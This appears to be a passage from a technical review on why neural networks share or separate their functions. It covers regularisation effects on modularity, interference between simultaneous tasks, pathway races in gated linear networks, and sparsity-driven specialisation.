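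Their other predictions also failed to varying degrees. In the original networks, dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised Q more than any other setting, especially by the upstream measures. They had expected it to spread functions out and lower Q. A penalty on squared weights (L2) also raised Q, although they had expected no effect, and a penalty on absolute weights (L1) did less than they had expected. In wider networks, dropout's advantage shrank, and L1 began to raise the downstream scores, until the penalty became strong enough to harm learning.

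Dropout hardly changed the number of clusters, but it made the units within each cluster behave more like copies of one another, perhaps because a copy can replace a unit that is switched off. Copies can produce a high Q without any separation of functions. If two units hold x1, two hold x2 and the only output is x1 + x2, Q is 0.5 when measured by covariance and 0 when measured by output sensitivity. Lange and colleagues therefore treat Q as a proxy, and they doubt whether digit recognition has a meaningful modular solution.

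### Interference between simultaneous tasks

A network may separate its tasks because it has to perform them at the same time. *Geometry of Shared Representations* (Henselman-Petrusek, Segert and colleagues, 2019) describes a trade-off that Musslick and colleagues had studied, in which shared representations speed up learning but cause interference when tasks run together.

Their example uses coloured words and two kinds of response, speaking and pointing, which gives four tasks. Suppose the word "green" appears in red ink. Code red as 1 and green as −1, so that the colour is c = 1 and the word is w = −1. A network with shared representations has one unit for colour and one for the word, and each response adds up whichever units are on. To name the colour, the network switches off the word unit and says 1, or "red". To name the colour and point to the word's meaning at once, it needs both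 units on, and then

speech = pointing = c + w = 0.

Neither response is correct. If each response has its own colour unit and word unit, the network can switch on the colour unit for speech and the word unit for pointing, which gives the required outputs of 1 for speech and −1 for pointing.

Separating functions slows learning. With 1,000 practice trials for each of the four tasks, a shared colour unit learns from 2,000 trials, while a colour unit dedicated to speech learns from only 1,000.

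Tasks interfere only when they have conflicting requirements for the same unit or response. The shared network could name the colour and point to it at the same time, because both responses depend on c. In the three-feature layer, where A = x1 + x2 and B = x2 + x3, both outputs can use x2 on every input. A trunk with two heads therefore doesn't have to separate its functions just because both heads always run.

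Henselman-Petrusek and colleagues looked for the predicted difference inside trained networks. In a shared code, the change in activity from speaking to pointing is the same for colours as for words, so the average activities for the four tasks form a parallelogram. In a separated code, the two changes involve different units, which distorts the parallelogram. They built a measure from this distortion and tested it on ten variants of a small network. For each variant, they trained ten copies on single tasks and ten on simultaneous tasks.

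Across all the benchmarks, the measure identified the type of training with more than 95% accuracy and correlated above 0.75 with the error on simultaneous tasks. Only estimates of the number of dimensions in the activity did as well. Standard similarity measures, including correlation and Euclidean distance, fell below at least one of these thresholds on some benchmarks. These results support the trade-off in small networks whose tasks were designed to conflict. They also give a reason to expect more sharing in a system that handles one request at a time than in one that must handle several at once.

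### A race between pathways

Even if a network has room for both shared and separate pathways, training may favour one kind. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analyses this in gated deep linear networks, which only multiply and add, except that gates switch units or connections on and off for each input. The gates let these networks compute nonlinear functions while keeping the mathematics of learning manageable.

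In the main example, a network has M groups of inputs and M groups of outputs, and each task maps one input group to one output group. Each input group has its own first layer of weights and each output group its own last layer, but all tasks share the same middle layer. The middle weights are therefore trained on M times as many tasks as any one set of outer weights.

Let b₁ be the strength of the outer layers for one component of the mapping, and b₂ the strength of the middle layer. For that component, the learning equations reduce to

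τ db₁/dt = (1/M) b₁b₂E and τ db₂/dt = b₁²E,

where τ sets the speed of learning and E is the remaining error. It follows that Mb₁² − b₂² never changes. If both strengths start near zero, b₂ stays close to √M times b₁, which is 2.6 times for M = 7. With seven groups on each side, Saxe and colleagues trained each input group with only four output groups. The network also performed perfectly on the 21 combinations it had never seen.

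The race appears when different pathways could solve the same problem. Suppose two tasks both require an output of 1 for an input of 1. One pathway serves both tasks, and each task also has a private one. Every pathway multiplies its input by two equal weights, a in the shared pathway and c in each private one, and its contribution is a² or c². Each task supplies half of the training, so the shared weights grow at twice the relative rate. If all the weights start at 0.01, then throughout training

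a/0.01 = (c/0.01)².

Learning stops when a² + c² = 1, which happens at a² = 0.99 and c² = 0.01. The shared pathway contributes 99% of the sum, although either kind of pathway could have contributed all of it.

This result depends on the starting weights and on the tasks. If the weights start at 0.5 instead, the shared pathway contributes only 61%. If one task requires 1 and the other −1, their effects on the shared pathway cancel at the start, so learning has to happen in the private pathways.

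The theory assumes that the gates come with the data, so the network never has to learn which pathway to use. It also assumes that the relevant correlations in the data have compatible structure across pathways, so that the network can learn the components of the mapping independently. The exact solution requires the weights to start in a special arrangement, although simulations from small random weights came close to the prediction. The main example also assumes that every task requires the same mapping.

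The first assumption may explain why the networks that Csordás and colleagues trained learned two separate adders, although a race that favours sharing should have produced one. Those networks had no built-in gates to route both pairs of numbers to the same weights.

### Making connections expensive

A penalty on weights discourages every connection, and its form affects whether a network spreads a function over many of them. Replacing one weight of 1 with two parallel weights of 0.5 halves the sum of squared weights (L2), leaves the sum of absolute weights (L1) unchanged, and raises the sum of the square roots of the absolute weights (L0.5) from 1 to 1.41. So L2 favours spreading, L1 is neutral and L0.5 favours concentration. L1 also pushes small weights towards zero as strongly as large ones, whereas the push from L2 weakens as a weight shrinks.

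*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* tests these penalties on a network with three middle layers of 300 units. The network takes two seven-bit numbers, a and b, and computes a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at once, with separate output units for each. For each function, the researchers kept the most important quarter of the weights in every matrix, excluding any with almost no effect.

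Their score, M, is different from Q. Let p_r be the share of a selected weight's importance that belongs to rule r. With five rules, the weight's concentration is

z = (Σ_r p_r² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5),

and M is the average of z, giving more influence to more important weights. A weight that serves one rule has a z of 1, one that serves two equally has 0.375, and one that serves all five equally has 0. The table gives the median M over 30 networks at the end of training.

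| L1 penalty | First block of weights | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Strength 1 | low | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Strength 5 | low | intermediate | 0.88 |
| Strength 10 | low | intermediate | 0.87 |

The penalty affected the third block most, which is nearest to the separate outputs. The first block, which receives the inputs that all the rules need, stayed much less specialised. L0.5 and L1 had similar effects, while L2 left larger and less selective sets of weights.

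Part of the rise in M could occur because strong penalties produce smaller sets. If each rule selected a random 25% of the weights, all equally important, M would be 0.51. If each selected a random 2%, M would be 0.95, because two rules would rarely select the same weight. The networks without a penalty were therefore less specialised than expected by chance, which is good evidence of sharing, but the 0.88 should be compared with the M of random sets of the same size.

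Removing all the weights except those selected for one rule gives more direct evidence. With a penalty of strength 5, the remaining weights kept that rule's accuracy close to the full network's, while accuracy on the other rules fell. The researchers also computed a(a + b) by running the weights for addition, then passing the result to the weights for multiplication. With the two strongest penalties, this did at least as well as the full network, so the parts could be reused when the researchers supplied the routing between them.

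### Limiting neurons and links

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, limited the connections between two parts of a network instead of penalising all connections. Each part had 100 recurrently connected units and received its own handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit if both were even or both odd, and the other otherwise. This task seems ideal for specialisation because each part could recognise its own digit and send the other part a single bit.

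If the fraction of possible links present between the parts is p, then 1/(1 + p) of all connections lie within a part. Subtracting the 0.5 expected by chance gives

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

This Q describes the wiring. To measure function, Béna and Goodman tested how much more each part contributed to recognising its own digit than to recognising the other digit. They used retrained outputs, weight masks and correlations between activations.

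The retraining and correlation measures showed specialisation rising only when Q exceeded 0.49 (fewer than 1% of the possible links). The mask measure showed it rising earlier, but it stayed modest until Q reached about 0.4 (11% of the links). At Q = 0.35 (18% of the links), the parts showed little or no specialisation. Fairly modular connections are therefore weak evidence that a network's parts have separate functions.

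*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, a later study by the same two researchers, varied more of the conditions. When each part received only its own digit, specialisation depended mainly on the number of links. When both parts received both digits, specialisation depended mainly on the size of the parts, and they specialised when neither had enough units to recognise both digits by itself.

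Scarcity had little effect when the tasks were hard to separate. Specialisation disappeared as the two digits became more strongly correlated, because recognising one digit revealed much about the other. Parts that received letters from two different sets specialised more than parts that received digits from the same set.

Specialisation also changed while a network was processing a single input. With many links between the two parts, it dropped as soon as they began to exchange information. If the images were noisy, it kept falling, because each step brought new information to exchange. Two measurements of the same trained network can therefore differ if one records activations before the exchange and the other after it.

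### Costs or task structure

The experiments on penalties and limited resources suggest that a network separates its functions only when its connections or units are penalised or limited. Without a penalty, the five arithmetic rules shared weights more than expected by chance, and parts with enough units learned both digits. The results for correlated digits show that such constraints aren't sufficient. They can even favour sharing, because computing a common feature once takes fewer connections than computing it twice. That may be why the first block of the arithmetic network remained shared under every penalty.

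The interference account predicts separation without such a penalty, provided that the tasks run together and make conflicting demands. The race account also needs no penalty, but it predicts sharing unless the tasks pull a common pathway in different directions. Research on simulated evolution has a similar division. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* cites Clune and colleagues (2013) for modular networks that arise when connections are penalized, and Kashtan and Alon (2005) for ones that arise when goals change in a modular way.

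These explanations are compatible, and each fits the conditions in which researchers tested it. The evidence that link penalties and the number of links matter is the most direct, because experiments changed them while keeping the tasks the same. The evidence for interference comes from changing the training schedule. The race explanation has the most precise mathematics, but it assumes that the routing is already in place, which is the assumption least likely to hold in an ordinary network.

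If a training penalty produced the separation, the measured overlap is partly a property of the training. The third block of the arithmetic network had an M of 0.28 or 0.88 for the same five rules, depending on how the network was trained, and Yang and colleagues' clusters likewise depended on the type of unit. When errors on one rule counted five times as much in training the arithmetic network, the sets of weights for other rules also changed, and how selective they were depended on which rule was emphasized.

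If interference produced the separation, the overlap reflects which tasks the network had to perform together, and changing the penalty should affect the overlap less than changing the schedule. If a race produced the sharing, the overlap reflects both how similar the tasks are and how large the starting weights were, which is unrelated to the tasks.

A researcher can tell these cases apart by retraining the network on the same tasks with different penalties, widths and starting weights, then changing the tasks while holding those settings fixed. This is practical for small networks but expensive for large language models. Han and colleagues compared finished models, so the domain-specific neurons they found could reflect the structure of language and reasoning, how developers trained the models, or both.
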